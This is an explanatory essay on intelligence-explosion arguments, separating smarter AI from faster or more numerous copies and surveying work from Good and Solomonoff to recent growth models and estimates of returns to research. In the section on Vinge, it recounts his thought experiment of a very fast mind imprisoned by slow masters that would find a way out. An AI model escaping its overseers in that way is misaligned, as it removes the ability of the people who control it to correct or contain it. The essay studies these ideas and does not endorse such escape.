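# Smarter AI or more AI: intelligence and compute throughput in arguments about an intelligence explosion

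## What is the difference between more intelligence and more throughput?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so that progress keeps accelerating. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an early form of this loop within the company, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and expects this trend, if it goes far enough, to end in a system that designs its own successor. The company says it has not reached that point.

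A successor AI may be better because it can do things its predecessor could not. It may also be no smarter but need less compute, so that the same hardware runs more copies, or work faster, so that each copy finishes sooner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the standard economic models of the loop combine all these improvements into a single quantity.

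Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and uses some of them to run 1,000 copies of its current model. Each copy writes code and fixes bugs at about the pace of a human engineer. Human researchers do what the model cannot, including deciding which experiments should get a large share of the hardware. The laboratory then gets a new model.

Suppose the new model needs a tenth of the compute to run and is otherwise identical to the old one. The same chips can now run 10,000 copies instead of 1,000. A bug that took one copy a week still takes one copy a week, but the laboratory can work on ten times as many bugs at once. Each copy fails where the old model failed. The laboratory can only try more often and keep the best attempt, which helps only if someone can tell which attempt is best.

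Suppose instead that the new model is ten times faster, with the same number of chips per copy. The laboratory still has 1,000 copies, and in a week they do as much work as 10,000 slow copies. The total is the same as with the model that needs fewer chips per copy, but the fast copies finish sequential work sooner. If a project has ten steps that each take a slow copy a week, and each step depends on the one before, it takes ten weeks however many slow copies there are. One fast copy finishes it in a week, provided that no step involves waiting for an experiment to run.

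Making researchers faster may also waste less effort than adding more of them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes the "stepping-on-toes effect", in which doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Speeding up the same researchers adds no one to coordinate with. The usual models apply the same penalty to the total quantity of labour, whether it comes from many slow workers or a few fast ones.

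Now suppose the new model costs as much as the old one and runs at the same speed, but can choose well among possible experiments, which no earlier model could. The laboratory still has 1,000 copies and no more hours of AI work than before, and those hours now have to cover one more kind of job. But the new model eases the laboratory's main bottleneck, which was that only a few humans could decide what to test. The cheaper model or the faster one would have left finished code waiting for those humans, whereas copies of this model can make some of the decisions themselves, so the backlog starts to clear.

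Three terms distinguish these gains. *Throughput* is the amount of work that AI systems complete per unit of time at a given level of capability. It equals the number of copies multiplied by the speed of each. *Capability* is which tasks a system can do and how well one copy can do them, however much compute that takes. *Efficiency* is the amount of work of a fixed quality that a laboratory gets from each unit of compute. A laboratory can raise throughput either by using its existing chips more efficiently or by buying more chips.

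Tadepalli and Eth and Davidson draw the line between capability and efficiency in different places. Tadepalli defines capability more narrowly, as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. If a model starts to write better code at the same cost, he counts the improvement as efficiency, because he assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a single task, so that doing it outstandingly well is worth the same as doing it adequately and cheaply. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count both new tasks and greater competence at old ones as capability, which is closer to the ordinary sense of "smarter". Tadepalli concedes that his definition allows quality to be traded for quantity within each task, although he objects to that trade in research as a whole. He finds it easier to accept within a task, which seems fair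 for debugging but much less so for choosing a research direction.

### Training, inference and experiments

So far the laboratory's chips have only run finished models, but AI research uses compute in three ways. *Training compute* is used to create models. *Inference compute* is used to run trained models, so it determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. *Experiment compute* is used to test research ideas, including through trial training runs.

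*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the three kinds of compute different roles in the loop. Training compute and the quality of the training methods determine how capable a model is, while inference compute and experiment compute are used to find better methods. A shortage of any one of the three, or of human labour or data, could hold back the rest. Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, so it describes only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves out any shortage of chips for training or experiments.

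The laboratory can move chips between these uses. If running the model comes to take a tenth as much compute, the laboratory could keep running 1,000 copies and move nine tenths of the inference chips to experiments or to training the next model. The efficiency gain can therefore go to whichever use is short of compute. If the laboratory instead runs 10,000 copies, they may generate far more ideas than the remaining chips can test.

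A single innovation can therefore produce several different gains. Suppose a researcher finds a training method that reaches a given level of performance with half the computation. The laboratory can spend as much on training as before and get a stronger model, or train an equally strong model for half the cost and use the savings elsewhere. Often it can also use the method to make a smaller model that performs as well as the old one. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so the laboratory can run more copies on the same budget. But if the method halves the cost of training without making the model smaller, each copy costs as much to run as before, and the same budget for running models supports no extra copies.

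*Effective training compute* is the usual measure of overall progress in training. It multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the training methods, so better methods count as extra hardware. Cunningham and colleagues find that better algorithms made it possible in 2026 to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text with 1/700 of the training compute needed in 2019. For that purpose, using the new methods is equivalent to having 700 times as many chips in 2019. They warn that a fuller measure would also have to cover performance on useful tasks and the possibility that methods help more at some scales than at others.

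The shorter phrase "effective compute" is ambiguous, because Tadepalli uses it for inference compute multiplied by efficiency, in units of one researcher's work. *Effective AI labour* is a clearer name for that quantity. Effective training compute measures how strong a model a laboratory could make, while effective AI labour measures how much work the laboratory can get out of the models it has. The two can grow at quite different rates.

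Estimating how much a gain in effective compute would add to throughput and how much to intelligence requires a judgement about how a laboratory would divide that gain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, say that effective compute for AI development has grown roughly tenfold a year, so six years of progress amount to a millionfold increase. They use Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and each significantly more capable. On that estimate, a laboratory that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would end with 30 million at 120 times human speed, a 4,000-fold rise in throughput. The rest of the gain would be in quality. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the new researchers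 would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one.

That split is one person's guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. The same millionfold gain could in principle produce far more researchers no better than the first 30,000, or a smaller number of much better ones. These outcomes would be very different, and the millionfold figure alone does not show which one a forecast predicts.

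### The feedback loop

In this loop, AI systems do research, and some of it turns up better methods for training and running AI systems. These methods give the laboratory more AI researchers, faster ones, or more capable ones on the same chips, and those researchers do the next round of research.

Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against the loop. Tadepalli notes that the field has already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of training data. Progress therefore speeds up if each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round will need, and slows down if it adds less, even with AI doing much of the work.

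A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of hardware. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers fixed too, so the acceleration must come from better software alone. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real process to do that, since some limit would presumably stop it first.

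People who describe the loop often have different ideas of which kind of gain keeps it going. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several dozen definitions. Erdil and Barnett describe a loop in which better software lets a laboratory "run even more virtual researchers". Ho and Whitfill describe AIs "smart enough to find new algorithms to make smarter AIs". Davidson and Houlden start their loop at the point where an AI company could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. That would give 900 times the throughput of the human staff with, by assumption, no gain in capability. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, includes gains in both throughput and capability. In its account, copying could add the equivalent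 of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on frontier AI, and these would then help to build "better successors".

### Gain per unit of what?

One could object that adding workers is ordinary growth, and that an intelligence explosion requires each unit to improve. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a unit.

If the unit is a chip, the claim is true of any software intelligence explosion and therefore almost uninformative. The stock of chips is fixed, so any increase in AI research labour is an increase per chip. The laboratory with 10,000 copies that each need less compute meets the requirement, although no copy is better than the model it replaced. Such efficiency gains yield more labour of the same kind, and Tadepalli compares them to population growth because they enlarge the workforce of automated researchers.

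If the unit is a copy, the claim is that the individual AI researcher has to improve from one generation to the next, which is substantive and may be false. That improvement might be only in speed, so someone who thinks an explosion needs *smarter* systems is making an even narrower claim.

| New model | Copies on the same chips | Throughput | Gain per copy | Gain per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
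| Ten times cheaper | 10,000 | 10 times | None | 10 times |
| Ten times faster, same chips per copy | 1,000 | 10 times | Speed | 10 times |
| Ten times faster, ten times the chips per copy | 100 | Unchanged | Speed | None |
| Can do a new kind of task | 1,000 | Unchanged | Capability | None on the old tasks |

The third row covers a case missing from the laboratory example. A company can sometimes make a model respond faster by giving each copy more hardware. Each copy then works faster, but each chip does the same amount of work as before, so a gain per copy need not be a gain per unit of compute. A ratio is not much use in the last row, because the laboratory has gone from no output on the new task to some output, which can't be expressed as a multiple of the old model's efficiency.

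Ord proposes the name "labour explosion" for what a model of the loop describes when it tracks only the efficiency of AI. He says such a model leaves out the intelligence explosion proper. He still thinks it is useful as a kind of lower bound, because at every point the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

The distinction affects what a forecaster should measure. GovAI reports that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, and that by September OpenAI's systems routinely completed tasks that would take days for the company's staff. Both findings are evidence about which work AI can take over. If throughput drives the loop, a forecaster would want to know the cost of that work and how many copies a laboratory could afford, which neither finding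 provides. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

The difference also affects what could stop the loop. A loop that runs on cheaper copies of the same model can stall on tasks that only humans can do, however many copies there are. One that runs on new abilities can stall because a fixed number of AI workers has to cover more and more kinds of work. Proposals for slowing the process also differ along these lines. GovAI's list of options includes a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to slow progress could give priority to limiting efficiency gains, because in his model an explosion requires fast enough gains, however quickly AI learns to do new tasks.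 But he counts better performance on an old task as efficiency, so his cap would have to restrain some of what most people would call smarter AI.

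## Did the first arguments rely on smarter machines or on faster and more numerous ones?

I. J. Good's argument, the usual starting point, relies on smarter machines. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

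Good's conclusion also requires design ability to rise enough at each step, a premise he left unstated. Without it, each machine might improve on the last by less and less. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Intelligence would then level off at about 21% above where it started. If every generation gained 10%, intelligence would increase a hundredfold within 49 generations.

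The thesis could also fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chalmers adds that the result depends on how intelligence is measured. If the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Good's earlier versions are less clearly about intelligence. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to be put to work on a better one. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then moves up to a baby and a baby Newton. People would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger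 machine". The new machine would be more efficient and have more hardware. Good presumably expected it to think better too, although he allows in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can.

In the same essay, Good considers machines that are fast but not very clever. They would translate languages and write music quickly, but most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good did not think speed and a large memory were enough for explosive progress. If machines could get no further, he thought, the main hope for it would lie in specially bred humans. He considered it "odds on" that machines could get further, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

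### Ten thousand duplicates

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff describes a feedback loop driven by the number of machines. He begins with a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in fields such as mathematics and computer science. He estimates that within about ten years people could build 10,000 copies of it, with a combined capacity close to that of all the scientists and engineers then advancing computer science. The cost of computing had been halving every four years, and he expects it to halve every two once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones.

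He puts this into two equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community at the start equal to 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the first equation, cheaper computing buys more researchers for the same money. According to the second, more researchers make computing cheaper at a faster rate. The constant *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years when humans work alone. Combining the two gives

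dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, doubling the community once it is large roughly quadruples the speed at which it grows. For any positive rate of spending, *c* then goes to infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if each year's budget would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 21.5 years, and with ten times the budget about 4.6. Solomonoff takes the infinity to mean that the equations stop being valid as it approaches, and claims only at least a hundredfold growth over the 11 years.

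All the growth in Solomonoff's equations is in throughput, and no machine is smarter than the first one. The growth comes from better hardware, so it isn't a software intelligence explosion. Solomonoff also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that each halving of cost is no harder than the last. Modern growth models usually drop both assumptions.

In an afterthought, he writes that two experts in one head are better than two in one room, because human scientists have to exchange ideas through speech, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expects a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to do far more than *n* times as much science, and thinks his estimate of the machine size needed to match the community was at least three to ten times too high. Good wrote similarly in 1962 that if machines communicated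 closely enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. If he and Good are right, enough extra hardware could make a smarter machine without any better design. But both argue from the slowness of human speech, which is weak evidence about how well a very large machine would think.

Early forecasts also used hardware to estimate when the first human-level machine would arrive. Vinge (1993) reports in *Technological Singularity* that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's processing power. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also works from estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computers would match it. Such estimates don't show whether later machines will be smarter or just more numerous.

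### The speed explosion

Chalmers distinguishes the argument about intelligence from one about speed, the "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by chip designers, that human-level AI systems take over the design work, and that they run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed grows without limit as the total time approaches four years. Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's equations are about the number of researchers. They are better described by the term "population explosion", which Chalmers suggests in a footnote for rapid growth in that number.

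In a pure speed explosion, the last designer has only ideas that the first could have had, but has them sooner. Each machine in a series could also be smarter than the one before and still take as long to design its successor. Chalmers therefore treats the speed and intelligence explosions as logically independent and stipulates that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. But the two work well together. If every two years of the designers' own time produced a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass any finite level within four calendar years. The laws of physics would stop the process before then, but perhaps only after it had gone far beyond human capacities.

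Chalmers also relies on speed for part of Good's argument. To conclude that machines far more intelligent than humans would soon follow the first somewhat more intelligent ones, he adds the premise that these machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Without that premise, or some other reason to expect smarter designers to finish sooner, the argument implies only that machines will eventually become far smarter than people. That could take centuries, which few people would call an explosion.

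Chalmers also shows that the loop doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one ability that helps to build systems with more of that same ability, and he suggests programming as a candidate. Other abilities would improve only if they are correlated with it, which has to be argued case by case. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

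### A very fast dog

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, was the first to use the word "singularity" for these ideas. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is more than a faster human-level mind. Even weak superhumanity worries him, and to explain why, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out.

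To show the limits of speed, he imagines running a dog's mind very fast and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, but dogs do no research for the extra speed to multiply. Human-level researchers already improve AI, so running them faster would produce more of that work. The comparison is stronger against an AI that cannot do some necessary part of the research, like the model in the laboratory example that could write code but not choose experiments.

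Vinge appeals to speed, not only to strong superhumanity, when he explains why progress would accelerate. He says humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He predicts that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals. However, the step from animals to humans required a new ability to imagine possibilities at all, while the step from humans to machines, as he describes it there, is mostly an increase in speed.

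In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The first two are gains in throughput, and the third is a gain in capability. Solomonoff's example of two experts in one head would be hard to classify.

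Bostrom then distinguishes what a system can do itself from what it can do by first building something else. He argues that any of the three could, given enough time, develop the technology to create the other two, so all three can achieve the same things indirectly. Their direct abilities are harder to compare. A fast mind does better on long chains of dependent steps, while a collective does better on work that divides into independent parts. He thinks a quality superintelligence might grasp and solve problems that, in practice, neither of the other two could solve directly.

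### Yudkowsky and Hanson on what makes growth fast

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how much further improvement an AI gets when it applies its thinking to getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He compares this return to the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, which is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. In the first human-made chain reaction, the factor was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If an AI's returns are below one, self-improvement dies out. If they are slightly above one, growth resembles that of the world economy. Yudkowsky expects them to be well above one.

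His comparison covers all three investments, but he expects better algorithms to matter most. In 1996 he had given a short version of the speed explosion argument, but by 2013 he no longer thought faster chips would contribute much, partly because new chip factories take so long to build. He also notes that the dominant species on the planet does not have the fastest neurons.

Much of his case comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If enlarging an ancestor's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, he argues, evolution would probably have needed much less time, because the size of an organ can change quickly under selection. Most of the difference must therefore lie in how the brain works. He also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last, as one would expect if better minds were rapidly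 getting harder to produce.

Human brains grew until they used about a fifth of the body's energy, even though a more efficient brain could have done the same thinking with less tissue and left more energy for the rest of the body. Yudkowsky infers that better brain design increased the benefit of having more brain. If AI is similar, a gain in capability would also make each additional chip more useful, so a forecaster could not simply add the gain from capability to the gain from more chips.

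Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn, so it is difficult to say how much of human success is due to better individual brains. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself, noting that anyone who credits nuclear weapons to large populations and writing must credit the brain with less. He answers in part that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Another objection is that humans crossed a threshold once, by acquiring language and abstract thought, and that nothing comparable lies ahead. He finds it implausible that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold, but he concedes that growth records can hardly settle the matter. He also accepts that evolving a mind and engineering one almost certainly differ in difficulty.

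The economist Robin Hanson holds the opposing view, which he and Yudkowsky debated in a series of posts that later became a book. As Yudkowsky reconstructs Hanson's position, which he says Hanson has not confirmed, growth comes from many intelligent agents who make discoveries, invent technologies and reinvest what they earn. In this account, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, just as no single person does. As AI labour became cheaper, it would do more of the economy's thinking, and growth would gradually rise to a higher rate.

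That higher rate could still be extraordinary. Yudkowsky describes an earlier paper by Hanson about an economy in which computers run emulations of human brains, so that money spent on hardware buys skilled workers. The world economy then doubles within months, even though no one in it is smarter than existing humans. Yudkowsky objects that Hanson leaves out agents who are smarter than humans and could invent still smarter ones. Hanson's result is still evidence that large numbers of ordinary minds could produce more than ordinary growth.

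Yudkowsky replies that numbers are a poor way to get more science. He mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who chose their moves by vote, although the team played far better than its best individual members. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum, which he says weakens the evidence substantially. He also thinks the number of scientists has grown much faster than scientific progress.

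Yudkowsky's own explanation for the poor returns on adding people weakens this argument against throughput, because it does not imply equally poor returns on adding copies of an AI. People cannot copy skills directly from one another, so they spend years in school learning what others already know, and they depend on institutions that he considers badly run. A skilled AI could be copied as often as the hardware allowed, and he says AI systems would probably scale better for that reason.

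### Is enough time ever enough?

In principle, a weaker mind with unlimited time can produce whatever a better one can. Yudkowsky imagines a person who cannot understand linear algebra but who is immortal and never bored. With enough paper, this person could work through a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and get the right answers without understanding them. Yudkowsky says that, in the relevant sense, even an immortal mouse could do this. The principle is useless for forecasting because no laboratory has unlimited time.

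Bostrom's point about indirect reach is more practical. Human-level AI researchers would only have to find out how to build a smarter system, not solve every problem that system could solve. Human researchers have been making AI more capable for decades without being superintelligent. On this view, an explosion could start with greater throughput and later produce smarter systems. The length of the first stage would depend on the kind of work needed to build a smarter system.

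Suppose the missing discovery would take an ordinary researcher a century and a better researcher a year. An ordinary researcher thinking a thousand times faster would finish in about five weeks, sooner than the better one. A thousand ordinary copies at normal speed could also finish in about five weeks if the work consists of testing separate ideas that are easy to check. If each step depends on the one before, the copies would still need close to a century. And if the discovery depends on a concept that ordinary researchers would never form, neither speed nor numbers will produce it directly.

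Yudkowsky argues that science benefits more from an extra decade than from extra people, because discoveries build on earlier ones. By this argument, when time is scarce, a faster mind is a better substitute for a smarter one than a larger workforce is.

Faster thinking speeds up research only when thinking is the bottleneck. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close overnight so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are the bottleneck there. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. He says that thinking twice as fast would not help astronomers who are waiting for telescope time, whereas sufficiently smarter astronomers might ask better questions or learn more from the data they already had.

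## Can growth in AI labour alone produce an explosion?

In the standard growth model it can, provided that each improvement adds AI labour faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. Solomonoff's model left out duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that allows for both, and several recent models of AI-driven research start from it:

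dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of a technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. *L* is the number of researchers working on it, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) is the *parallelisation penalty*, which allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5 it raises the speed by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) is *idea difficulty*. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

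growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the technology improves fourfold, and each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. Progress never stops, but a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. According to Ord, Jones explained exponential growth by arguing that better technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

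When *L* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is the *returns to research*, or *r*. If *r* is 2, the technology doubles twice each time research input doubles. Solomonoff's model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which makes *r* infinite.

### Letting AI do the research

Better technology doesn't usually create more researchers directly. A more efficient chess program adds nobody to the team that writes chess programs. But if AI does the research, more efficient AI gives a laboratory more research labour from the same chips. Suppose AI does all of it. Then

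L = C·A

where *C* is the compute that the laboratory uses to run AI researchers, and *A* is now the efficiency of its AI, in research labour per unit of compute. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* gives

growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With *C* fixed, only *A* can change the growth rate. Higher efficiency adds labour, which raises the growth rate by a factor of A^λ. But it also means the laboratory has used up more of the easy ideas, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of A^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, and slows down if λ < β.

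Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r is easy to confuse with λ/β because both have their threshold at 1. But if λ is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, λ/β is 4 and Ord's r is 1.75.

Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 and the growth rate rises in proportion to *A*^0.1, so it doubles by the time *A* has doubled ten times, to about 1,000 times its starting value. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and the growth rate halves over the same ten doublings. These effects are mild at first, and the table shows how they add up if *A* starts growing at a rate that would double it every month.

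| Returns to research | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6) | 7.2 months | 10.8 months | 12.6 months |
| r = 1 (λ = 0.5) | 10 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| r = 0.8 (λ = 0.4) | 14.4 months | 43 months | 101 months |

At r = 1.2, *A* goes to infinity after a little over 14 months. At r = 0.8 there is no explosion, but the laboratory still gets a thousandfold gain in efficiency in about the same time.

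The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With r still at 1.2 but no parallelisation penalty (λ = 1, β = 0.83), the growth rate would double after six doublings of *A* instead of ten.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows. Now suppose the number of papers rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency goes to infinity after eight months. Progress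 speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month throughout, so in this model an explosion does not require smarter AI.

Whatever r is, progress would also get a one-off boost when AI took over from human researchers, because *L* would jump. A hundredfold rise in *L* would speed up progress about sixfold at λ = 0.4 and sixteenfold at λ = 0.6. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, and guess that the extra labour could shorten this to a month or two. They calculate that if the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would still improve roughly thirtyfold within the first year. Society could therefore have to cope with very rapid change even while progress was slowing.

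### A labour explosion

Because *A* measures efficiency, these equations describe what Ord calls a labour explosion. Economists have a good reason to start with efficiency, because it has a natural scale. If the same work takes half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Intelligence has no such scale, which is why Chalmers restricted Good's argument to certain measures. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. The same history of chess programs shows linear progress in ratings but exponential progress on the more basic measure.

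No one knows whether r would be higher or lower in a model of rising intelligence. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, write that greater intelligence might improve research far more than greater numbers of AIs do, which would raise r. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and slower growth in the output of research would lower r.

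Ord's view that the labour model gives a kind of lower bound is reasonable, because adding the option of making AI more intelligent can't make the best available path worse. But the bound holds only if the equations accurately describe what extra labour can achieve, and they may overestimate it.

Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed his equation for a whole economy, in which research input and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. A software intelligence explosion would multiply research input many times over within a few years. The equation has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so a large enough *L* produces almost any amount of progress almost immediately. But they say even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would have to wait for experiments to finish and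 some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of software limits how much progress a sudden increase in research can produce. This is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill say it is harder to estimate.

### How long each round takes

In the equations, progress is also continuous, and every small gain in efficiency immediately adds labour. In practice a laboratory has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it benefits. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, the laboratory completes only finitely many rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite at that date, however large r is.

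Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires the gains from successive rounds to add up without limit and the times those rounds take to add up to a finite total. The rounds of the speed explosion meet the second condition because each takes half as long as the one before. If rounds instead take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (a half, a third and a quarter of the original time), they also shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gain from each round. If the rounds shorten fast enough, the process can reach infinity even when each round adds the same fixed amount.

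Running more copies of an AI researcher may do little to shorten a round. Ten times as many copies can test more ideas in the same period, but if the next system takes three months to train, they still wait three months for it. Faster copies would also have to wait, but they would finish their own part of the work sooner. The formula L = C·A does not distinguish between more copies and faster ones.

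Eth and Davidson think that long training runs would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it. A laboratory that became 30 times more efficient at training could, for example, make each run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. If every run were somewhat shorter than the last, training times could approach zero. Laboratories could also rely more on improvements that don't need a long run, such as better prompts or *scaffolding*, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools.

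Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily short. An AI system might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for the main phase of training take months to develop and apply, and a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips might take decades. He seems right that there is a limit, since cutting training from three months to one is very different from cutting it to a second.

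This matters most to people who use "intelligence explosion" to mean infinite growth in a finite time, as Cunningham and colleagues do. Even if every round takes the same amount of time, progress can keep accelerating without an asymptote if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord's example is growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In many economic models, such figures would be a sign of an approaching asymptote, but if the pattern continued there would never be one.

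If every round instead multiplied *A* by the same factor, growth would accelerate only while the rounds were getting shorter. Once they reached their minimum length, growth would continue at a steady exponential rate and eventually level off near some ceiling. Ord finds this sequence quite plausible. The steady rate could still be far higher than anything human researchers have achieved.

### Estimates of the returns to research

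Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey four ways to estimate r from past data. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. With enough data, one can also fit an approximate form of Jones's equation by linear regression, or add random shocks to the equation and find the parameters that make the observed history most likely. For fields with little data, including most kinds of software, they recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a wide range of plausible values and use the few available observations to narrow it.

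Estimates for software are mostly higher than those for the whole economy. The table includes Epoch AI figures that Eth and Davidson report, and a rough calculation from Ho and Whitfill's data on OpenAI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
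| Computer vision | 1.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |
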